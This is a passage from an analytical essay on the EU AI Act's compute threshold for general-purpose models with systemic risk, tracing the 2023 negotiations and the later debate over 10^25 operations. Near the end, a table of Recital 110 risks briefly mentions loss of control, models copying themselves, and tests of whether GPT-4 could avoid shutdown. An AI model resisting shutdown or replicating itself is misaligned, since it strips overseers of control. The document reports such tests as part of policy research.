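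The evidence from 2023 mostly supports Mazzini on time pressure. Members who had not planned in February to cover generative AI in depth agreed on rules for it over 11 days in April. In May, Tudorache stressed the need to finish the negotiations with the Council before the end of the parliamentary term, according to Agence Europe's *Despite “major battles” ahead*. The first trilogue directly followed the plenary vote in June, which Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023) called "extraordinary". The adopted recitals once say "fundamental models" instead of foundation models, but this is weak evidence of haste, since the amendments on disability rights also contain spelling mistakes.

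Haste explains only part of what Mazzini and other critics dislike about the Act. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon supports rewriting the law but rejects what he takes to be Mazzini's implicit charge that all the trouble comes from the general-purpose rules. He finds big problems in the Act's basic legal concepts. Silicon Continent, also a critic, points out that the high-risk categories were there before the rush. Uuk is right that the problem was not new, even though the negotiation was fast. Lawmakers had considered general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, as AP reported, and the Council had spent a year on them. But in February 2023, Parliament's lead negotiator did not intend to address them in any depth.

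The claim about apocalyptic scenarios has the least support, at least for this stage. The MEPs distanced themselves from the pause letter's alarmism in their own letter, and Article 28b is mainly a list of duties about data, documentation, energy and copyright. Legislators who feared extinction would probably not have given a small open-source model the same basic duties as GPT-4 and only asked an office to count the large training runs. The MEPs' letter and the recitals suggest that the drafters feared being surprised again. TVBS News connects the pause letter and Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI to the idea of "systemic risk", which entered the Act only after Parliament had adopted its position.

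## The negotiation over a stricter tier, October–December 2023

Until October 2023, no draft of the AI Act set heavier duties for the most capable models. On 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed a stricter tier for these models in a note to the member states' ambassadors. By 9 December, negotiators had agreed on such a tier and on a numerical threshold to define it.

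The phrase "systemic risk" appeared in that note thirteen days before Biden signed the executive order to which TVBS News partly traced it. The EU also had a source of its own, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which gives all online platforms some basic duties and makes the very large ones assess systemic risks. Kutterer finds in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the rules for general-purpose models follow the same structure. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cited the Digital Services Act when it recommended lighter burdens for models without systemic importance.

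### Spain's three tiers

The note, a Council of the EU paper for limited circulation, described possible compromises but did not draft any articles. All providers of foundation models would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it against standard benchmarks, and give firms that built on it the information they needed. The Council's 2022 text had exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses, but Spain proposed that they also have to detect and prevent those uses.

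Spain proposed further duties for "very capable" foundation models, whose abilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and which people might not yet fully understand. Before release, testers vetted by a new AI Office would probe the model for weaknesses, and the provider would need a system for assessing and reducing risks. After release, independent auditors would check that the provider was complying.

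A separate tier covered general-purpose AI systems used "at scale", which Spain provisionally defined as 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The Digital Services Act uses the same 45 million figure to define a very large platform. Providers would also need outside testing and a system for managing risk, because wide adoption could increase the risks.

One tier depended on what a model could do and the other on how many people used the product. A legislator reacting to ChatGPT's popularity would want the user test, while one worried about where the technology was heading would want the capability test, because a newly released model can be dangerous before it has any users.

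Nobody had a reliable way to measure the relevant capabilities, so the presidency suggested using training compute as a stand-in. It gave no figure but said the threshold should correspond to the most capable models "expected to be released in 2024/25", so that the tier would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force.

This forecast is the clearest in any of the Council's drafts, though it covers only the next year or two. The presidency expected stronger models soon but didn't say whether they would approach human abilities. Its examples of systemic risk were danger to life or public health and harm to democracy through mass disinformation. The presidency also expected models to become more efficient, and wanted the Commission to be able to adjust or replace the compute measure.

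### Three governments object

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models, according to a later Council of the EU note. But the law firm Taylor Wessing reported that a deal on tiers had seemed likely and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November, and negotiators then argued over who would define the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months. Parliament thought the decision too important for that and wanted the criteria in the Act. Later drafts followed Parliament's approach, which helps to explain why the law contains a numerical threshold.

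Spain also wanted the Commission to have exclusive powers to investigate certain obligations and to demand access to models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The talks broke down at a technical meeting on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy led opposition to any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early. Another meeting on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Bareis (2023), writing the day before the final trilogue was due to begin, described a deadlock caused by "Europe's most powerful economies".

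According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, the three governments preferred "mandatory self-regulation". Companies would follow codes of conduct, and the law would set minimal requirements. Taylor Wessing reported two main objections to the tiers. They would create a regulation within the regulation and undermine the Act's focus on uses, and they would hold back European developers just as these were starting to catch up with American and Chinese competitors.

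Some people who wanted binding rules accepted the objection about the Act's structure. Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told reporters that regulating foundation models "goes against the logic of the entire law" (The Independent). McGowan still wanted the rules, because without them nobody would be accountable to the companies that built services on the models.

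### What the companies wanted

The firms with the most to lose in Europe were Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one that had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million. Both opposed the stricter tier. A start-up that hopes to build a leading model has reason to dislike rules for leading models, and the user test might also have caught a European firm with a modest model and many business customers. However, the heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on American companies, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would let competitors to those companies emerge "without onerous restrictions".

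Aleph Alpha was less hostile to a stricter tier than the governments defending it. In the European AI Forum's joint statement *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), Aleph Alpha and two other companies said they did not oppose a multi-tiered approach. They accepted that very capable models "can pose increased risks", but objected to defining the upper tier by compute, which they said had no bearing on a model's risk.

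They proposed sorting models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, a risk analysis and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while one that kept its model closed would face outside testing and independent audits, whatever the model could do. This would have suited European companies with an open approach, but it would have exempted even a very capable open model from the strictest checks.

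Other companies were divided. Stanford CRFM reported that foundation model developers in DigitalEurope, a trade association, opposed a two-tier regime, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, supported requirements on foundation models. Many smaller firms build on other companies' models, so requirements on the developers of those models would make compliance easier for them.

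Google made the most detailed case against the thresholds in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, an October 2023 paper. It argued that compute predicts capability only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. When these improve, a developer can get better performance from fewer operations. As examples, Google cited Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well. Google also argued that two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in safety if only one developer had tested its model carefully.

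Google also thought it futile to judge a model by its number of users. It argued that a few users in critical sectors could cause serious damage with one model while millions of people might use another for trivial tasks, and that no one could know the number of users until after release. Google wanted negotiators to drop the tier for widely used systems. If they insisted on a tier for capable models, Google wanted it based on performance tests, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how they were made.

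Much of this was reasonable, and Spain had already conceded that compute was only a stand-in. But Google admitted that suitable tests were at an early stage and that the field had no settled standards for them. It wanted to leave the details to voluntary codes. Its approach would have left the upper tier without a working definition until industry, experts and regulators agreed on one.

None of these opponents argued that AI was advancing slowly. Google argued that because the technology was "still rapidly developing", capability indicators fixed in law could become obsolete very quickly. It also accepted that future models might have new capabilities that brought new safety risks. The European AI Forum complained that a compute threshold would need constant updating. The three governments' reported arguments were about competitiveness and the structure of the law. Since both sides expected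 fast progress, that expectation cannot by itself explain who wanted the stricter tier. Spain responded to it with a threshold that the Commission could update, and Google with voluntary codes.

### Where the figure came from

In June 2023, Parliament had asked for a "very high threshold" for large training runs without suggesting a figure. The following month, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a simple rule, which Kutterer quotes: regulators could assume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", might have capabilities dangerous enough to risk severe harm to public safety. Kutterer also credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, with introducing the idea of regulating capable models through compute.

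Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works on catastrophic risks, brought the same concern directly to the negotiators. In *RCG Position Paper*, Bas (2023) urged them to set the initial compute threshold at 10^24, which only seven existing models had passed. Bas argued that compute correlates strongly with performance and is easy to measure. Bas also argued that the threshold should fall as better algorithms made dangerous abilities reachable with less compute, and rise as people learned to manage existing models.

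On 30 October Biden's executive order required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, according to Kutterer. That is a hundred-thousandfold range, and it would have taken in anything from fairly small language models to systems that did not yet exist. The successive drafts show how they narrowed it down:

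| Draft | Compute test | User test | Extra duties for the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October, Spanish presidency | Based on the best models expected in 2024/25, no figure | Separate tier: 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | Outside testing, independent audits, risk assessment |
| 28 November, Spanish presidency | 10^26 | 10,000 business users | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
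| 6 December, Commission | 10^25 | No automatic test, but the number of users counts when officials designate a model | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity, evaluation, adversarial testing, energy reporting |

The Commission wrote its own compromise text on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept a stricter tier based initially on compute, and relied on codes of practice to spell out the duties. Taylor Wessing noted that it did not mention sanctions. Spain's version of 28 November, in another Council of the EU paper, took "most recent feedback from the delegations" into account. It no longer included outside testers and auditors, and it contained what the presidency itself called "very limited obligations".

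The 10^26 threshold in that version matched the American one. By outside estimates, no model on the market had used that much compute, so the compute test would not have covered any model at first. This is consistent with Spain's October plan to target the models of 2024/25, but a threshold that high would also have suited governments that wanted as few rules as possible. The text contains no explanation for the choice.

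Meanwhile the definition had widened to include existing models. In October a very capable model was one that went beyond the state of the art. By 28 November high-impact capabilities were those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This wording covered the best models already on sale, but the compute threshold was still too high to include them. On 6 December the threshold dropped tenfold and covered at least one of them, GPT-4.

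It isn't clear who asked for the lower figure. The Commission's text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, uses 10^25 without explaining the choice, and Kutterer found it unclear how the lower threshold related to the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the idea. Parliament is the most likely source of pressure, because it had wanted stricter rules throughout and the Commission strengthened the upper tier's duties in the same text.

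The user test, by contrast, became weaker. In the 28 November draft, 10,000 business users were enough on their own to create a presumption that a model had a significant impact on the EU market, and its provider would have had to notify the Commission. In the 6 December draft, the same number appeared only in an annex, in square brackets, among the factors for designating a model individually. The edit seems to have been hurried, because the article on classification still refers to "points a) and b)" although the old point b, on a model's reach, is gone. The user criterion also has a stray number 4 in a list of lettered items.

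Stanford CRFM had defended this kind of test five days earlier, arguing that governments should base their scrutiny on a model's demonstrated impact on society, measured for instance by its paying customers or the number of products built on it. It accepted other measures only as a fallback, in case nobody could measure impact well enough by the time the law applied. The negotiators did roughly the reverse, making compute an automatic criterion for the stricter tier and leaving the number of users to officials' judgement. They may have agreed with Google that the number of users was a poor sign of danger, or found users hard to count. The presidency had acknowledged in October that it still lacked a method for counting users of downloadable software.

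### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models during its first part. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported that models above 10^25 training operations would fall into the stricter tier automatically and that an annex would set criteria for other cases, citing a document seen by the news site Euractiv. On these points the negotiators accepted the Commission's text. The final Act reduced the tier's six duties to four by combining evaluation with adversarial testing and leaving energy use to the technical documentation.

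France, Germany and Italy got codes of practice as a way to comply, but the codes supplemented binding duties rather than replacing them. The requirements for most models stayed close to documentation and copyright. Parliament got its stricter tier, with a recital listing possible harms from disinformation to biological weapons, and some control over later changes. Spain had wanted the Commission to update the thresholds through implementing acts, which give national governments more influence, but had warned the other governments that it might have to concede delegated acts to Parliament on some points. The text of 6 December used delegated acts. It mentioned better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold, and the Commission could raise or lower it.

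According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting from the event, officials at a Commission briefing on 11 December said they had chosen the figure to include important generative AI models. They would not say which existing models it covered, because companies were "best placed to make this assessment", and they denied having written the rules with particular companies in mind. This is a second-hand account of an explanation given after the deal, but it is consistent with the change from 10^26. Spain had first aimed at models that did not yet exist, while the Commission's final figure also covered the best models available in 2023.

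Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the threshold was too high. *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) estimated that only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24, because models of that size already showed safety and cybersecurity risks that "cannot be left to self-regulation". Hacker argued that cost was no obstacle, citing a study by the Future Society, a non-profit, that put compliance at roughly 1% of the development costs of such models.

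Hacker's reasoning differs from the reasoning Spain gave in October. People who thought the dangers were already present, such as Hacker and Bas, wanted a lower threshold. Anderljung and colleagues looked mainly at what the next models might be able to do, and gave a higher threshold as an example. The EU's threshold was between the two and covered only the newest models.

A threshold of 10^24 would have put Claude, Google's Bard and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, in the upper tier. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, presented the deal as a limit on how "the advanced ChatGPT model" could operate, which was accurate for GPT-4, the model available to paying customers. But GPT-3.5 had only the basic duties unless the Commission designated it. The 10,000-customer test would very probably have put it in the upper tier automatically.

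## How the 10^25 threshold works and which models it has caught

The compute threshold that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 remains in Article 51 of the Act. A model that exceeds it enters the stricter tier, but its maker can contest the classification. The Commission can also add models far below the threshold.

### From training run to classification

Under the current wording, published as *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article then adds a presumption, as a stand-in for the assessment, that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities.

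On a strict reading, this means a company could have to notify the Commission about a model trained with less compute than the threshold. If an efficiently trained model matched the best in the world after 5 × 10^24 operations, it would have high-impact capabilities by definition. But the Act sets no benchmark score for deciding when a model has reached that level, so in practice classification depends mostly on the operation count.

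Under Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when a model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. Companies usually know before training starts because they reserve their chips well in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put that moment at roughly one to three weeks before the final training run. They suggested a first notice around then and fuller ones once the model was trained and finished. They acknowledged that a notice about a model that does not exist yet is of limited use for judging its risks.

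The provider can submit its argument against the classification with the notification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this argument has to rest on what the model can do. That suggests that good safeguards would not be enough on their own. If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

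The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. These cover the model's size, the size or quality of its data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the numbers of business and end users.

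A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market because of its reach, but in the final Act this is only one consideration among several. The European Commission said in its questions and answers that a model below the 10^25 threshold might pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software and tools that people build around a model). A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

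The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is worded as a duty, but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. Once it adopts one, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations for every parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model). It then works out how to change each parameter to make the prediction better, which takes about four more. Erben and colleagues therefore use this approximation:

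operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | About 30 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times above |

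The approximation leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, but it is good enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama model, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the approximation.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, but its training compute is well below the 10^25 threshold, while Llama's is well above it. DeepSeek-V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model to process each token, and only the active parameters count toward training compute.

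A regulator that doesn't know the number of tokens can estimate the compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they actually reach, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, they would have needed about 67 days for the whole run and would have passed 10^25 operations on the eighteenth day. In July 2024 Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of 100,000 of these chips. At 40% of top speed, that cluster could have passed the threshold in three days.

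Which computation to count is less clear than how to count it. Under the Act's recitals, the total includes computation used for any activity intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating synthetic data (text written by another model). Erben and colleagues proposed counting computation that directly changes the model's own parameters. They would have left out the computation used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data in many training runs, but they acknowledged that this was hard to reconcile with the recital.

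They also considered a developer that merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. They recommended counting only the largest component rather than the total of 10^26, because combining existing models does not necessarily produce new abilities. They admitted that a company could use this rule to hide computation, and thought regulators might have to revisit it if that happened.

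The same Commission guidelines set a much lower indicator for a general-purpose model, 10^23 operations, and GPT-3's training used three times that many. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather, however much computation went into them. Smaller models produced from a larger one count as general-purpose if the larger one did.

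A firm that adapted Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider only if it used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of what the original took and more than the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so almost all the responsibility stays with the original developer, roughly as the Future of Life Institute and the smaller companies had asked in 2021–23. If the adapting firm cannot find out how much computation the original took, the guidelines use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

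### A definition that moves and a number that doesn't

The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones "at any given point in time", as the Commission puts it in its questions and answers. A model that met the definition in 2024 could therefore stop meeting it by 2026 because newer models had overtaken it. The threshold instead uses training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations stays above 10^25 however much other models improve.

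This matters because training runs are growing quickly. Erben and colleagues reported that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and by 40–50% during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a new threshold.

The moving definition fits an expectation that models would keep improving, but it fits less well with a fear of particular dangerous abilities. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out, but it may no longer match the most advanced models, and on paper it could then leave the tier. The fixed number partly prevents this, since an ageing model above 10^25 stays in the tier until its provider persuades the Commission to let it out. I doubt anybody planned this, because the Act's stated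 reason for changing the figure is to keep up with the state of the art.

The Commission has also justified the threshold on the grounds that the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood" (quoted in Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*). That was a fair description of GPT-4's successors in 2023, but it is a weaker reason for supervising models of that size three years later, when many companies have trained them and millions of people have used them.

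### How many models are above the line

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so counts of models above the threshold are outside estimates. In mid-2024 the threshold still covered only a handful of models, much as Hacker had estimated in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified about 20 by early 2025 and more than 30 by June of that year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

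Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to project the total number of models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range for an office to plan its staffing. Even the lowest projection was several times the number of models the negotiators could have had in mind.

The duties for this tier are based on the assumption that it will contain few models. They include adversarial testing and tracking serious incidents for each model, and the regulator has to be able to check the results. It could get to know each developer's work closely if there were four models, but with a hundred it would probably have to choose which to examine, and the threshold would not help it choose.

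### The case for raising it

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they thought the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold was best used to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models so that regulators could examine them properly. They wanted a twice-yearly review of the number of models captured, recent gains in capability, and improvements in efficiency.

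Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that would adjust itself, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission would not have to legislate for each change, but companies could not be sure in advance whether a planned model would be covered, and the leading laboratories could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The group preferred continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own expertise.

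Two American states have set higher thresholds than the EU. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 operations. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, combines 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, and also covers models trained on the outputs of such a model. California requires a state department to review its definition by 1 January 2027, while the EU has set no date for reviewing its own.

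A higher threshold would also make better use of the provider's right to object. At present, a company with an unremarkable model just above 10^25 has to argue that the model doesn't belong in the tier. That argument should get easier each year as the frontier advances, but the company still has to write it and the Commission still has to read it, for a model that neither thinks is at the frontier.

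### The case against

Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that they cut the computation needed for a given ability in language models to roughly a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026, one twenty-fifth as much. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch every model with that ability, but may have to keep raising it to catch only the leading models.

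Article 51 does not settle which of these the Commission should do. It gives two reasons for a change: algorithmic improvements, which let developers reach a given level with less computation, and more efficient hardware, which makes larger runs affordable. The wording about the "state of the art" favours tying the threshold to the leading models. But Hacker's 2023 case for 10^24 rested on the dangers of models that already existed, and those dangers remained in 2026 even though the leading models had become much better.

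Erben and colleagues knew about this problem. They recommended a higher threshold partly because they believed compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, although they called the measurements very uncertain. They warned that if efficiency began to grow faster than compute, the threshold might have to be lowered, and it would then also cover many older models. They wrote that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

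In December 2026 Anthropic, a leading laboratory and the maker of the Claude models, published evidence that their assumption no longer held, at least for its own models. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

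The Act counts more than the first stage of training, so it matters whether Anthropic's total covers all of it. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes the later stage of reinforcement learning. Another commenter pointed out that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

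If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, as Erben and colleagues advised, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen outside the presumption. Anthropic might still have had to notify the Commission because of what the models could do, and the Commission could have designated them, but the automatic test would have missed models at the frontier. This is a serious argument against the higher threshold, including in the Californian and New York laws. It does not show that 10^25 is right, and it is unclear from Kaplan's statement whether any of the models used less compute than that.

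Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of other companies' models too, some of the models counted above may not have crossed the threshold.

Kaplan's article mainly discussed a different metric, pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this metric. Unlike an operation count, loss reflects better algorithms, but it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and laboratories have rarely published it. Article 51 would allow the Commission to add such an indicator alongside compute, if it could get the figures.

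Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers who advise companies, think any rule based on the number of operations will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold and sell a worse model. But they accept that companies need a clear line, and that a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty. They don't propose a replacement. Google made similar complaints in 2023 and suggested only performance tests that did not yet exist.

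### A protein model below the line

Changing the general threshold would do little about specialised models, which can be risky at a much smaller scale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, its structure or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The two larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an online service that filters requests for safety.

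Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They called this judgement subjective and cited other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real risk. They concluded that makers of such models should have the duties that come with systemic risk, including assessing and reducing the danger of misuse.

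The Commission's guidelines make it difficult to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the guidelines treat the ability to generate language as the sign of generality, on the grounds that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 works with proteins rather than language. The Act's drafters had evidently thought about models of this kind, since the Annex XIII criteria for designation include the type of a model's inputs and outputs and give biological sequences as an example.

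Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act itself is more open than this. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model has that many parameters. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

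Their argument has a weak point in its arithmetic. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version and conclude that it exceeds the guidelines' 10^23 indicator tenfold. But multiplying 6 by its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report gives only 6.5 × 10^21 operations, about a fifteenth of the indicator. The published total almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which the same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23, or more if the model was trained on its data several times.

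So the version that worries them most, because anyone can run it without filters, meets neither part of the Commission's indicator. That makes the legal route to designation harder than they suggest. It also strengthens their broader point, since regulators can learn very little about a model like this one from a threshold built around language models. In the US, Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It required reports on them at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general figure. The Trump administration has since revoked the order.

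### The Commission waits

By early December 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Some of the same governments had resisted having a stricter tier at all in 2023, so they would have good reason to want a higher threshold now, which would keep the tier small.

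Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves in May 2026, when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. It amended the Act to deal with problems in applying it, such as missing technical standards. One result, according to the European Parliament's research service, was the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 51, which contains the threshold, did not change. That doesn't necessarily mean the legislators were happy with the figure, because they had already given the Commission the job of updating it.

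The Commission may be cautious about changing the threshold. Bertuzzi described a choice between adapting to the market and giving companies legal certainty, and a company that has planned a training run for 2027 will not want a new threshold halfway through. The Commission would also have to decide whether to raise or lower it, and the best evidence on that changed between the 2025 study and Kaplan's article.

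The scientific panel could advise on the question, but the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November. The threshold was not among the subjects they discussed for their initial work, which the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists as evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

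## The risks the law lists for the most capable models

Recital 110 of the Act contains the legislators' fullest list of the dangers they had in mind for the most capable models. It includes weapons and loss of control, two of the subjects that the scientific panel took up first. The list ranges from biased answers, which users were already getting in 2023, to models copying themselves, something no public model could do then. It contains no dates or probabilities, and because it is in a recital it imposes no duty by itself. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not name any.

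### Reach or harm

Article 3(65), which Uuk and colleagues quote in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market through either reach or actual or foreseeable harm, and can spread at scale down the value chain.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 required a systemic risk to involve both reach and harm. The final Act replaced "and" with "or", so either is enough. The earlier wording might have excluded a model that could help to make a weapon but had few users. The final wording covers that model, as well as a very popular one whose harms nobody has yet identified. A legislator worried about ChatGPT's popularity and one worried about weapons could both accept this.

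### Existing harms and missing abilities

The European Commission's *Recital 110* first lists broad harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Much of this resembles the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess illegal content and effects on elections, public security and health. The recital then lists factors that make systemic risks worse, including a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, and how easily people can remove its safeguards.

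The last sentence lists risks that unnamed "international approaches" have identified "so far". Nearly all of them appear in two documents from the weeks before the December deal. One is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, voluntary guidance from a group of large industrial democracies. The other is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to at the start of November.

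The table compares the list with those documents and with what GPT-4, the best-known advanced model of 2023, could do. The GPT-4 results come mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's own account of its safety tests.

| Risk in Recital 110 | Source of the wording | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models not aligned with human intent | UK government's Bletchley text, almost word for word | People already misused models; GPT-4 was ineffective at avoiding shutdown in early tests |
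| Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | G7 code, slightly shortened | Partial: GPT-4 sped up research but made many errors |
| Offensive cyber abilities | G7 code, shortened | Partial: GPT-4 could draft phishing emails but was poor at building attacks |
| Use of tools, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | G7 code, almost word for word | Partial: GPT-4 could use software tools, but no public model could take over infrastructure |
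| Models copying themselves or training other models | G7 code, word for word | GPT-4 failed tests of self-replication |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | G7 code, reworded | Already a harm of products in use |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | G7 code, reordered | Already a harm of products in use |
| A chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community | G7 code, word for word | Hypothetical |

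To assess weapons risks, OpenAI had outside experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It was most likely to help people without scientific training. But its longer answers were often vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to make a weapon, since making one would also require equipment and controlled materials.

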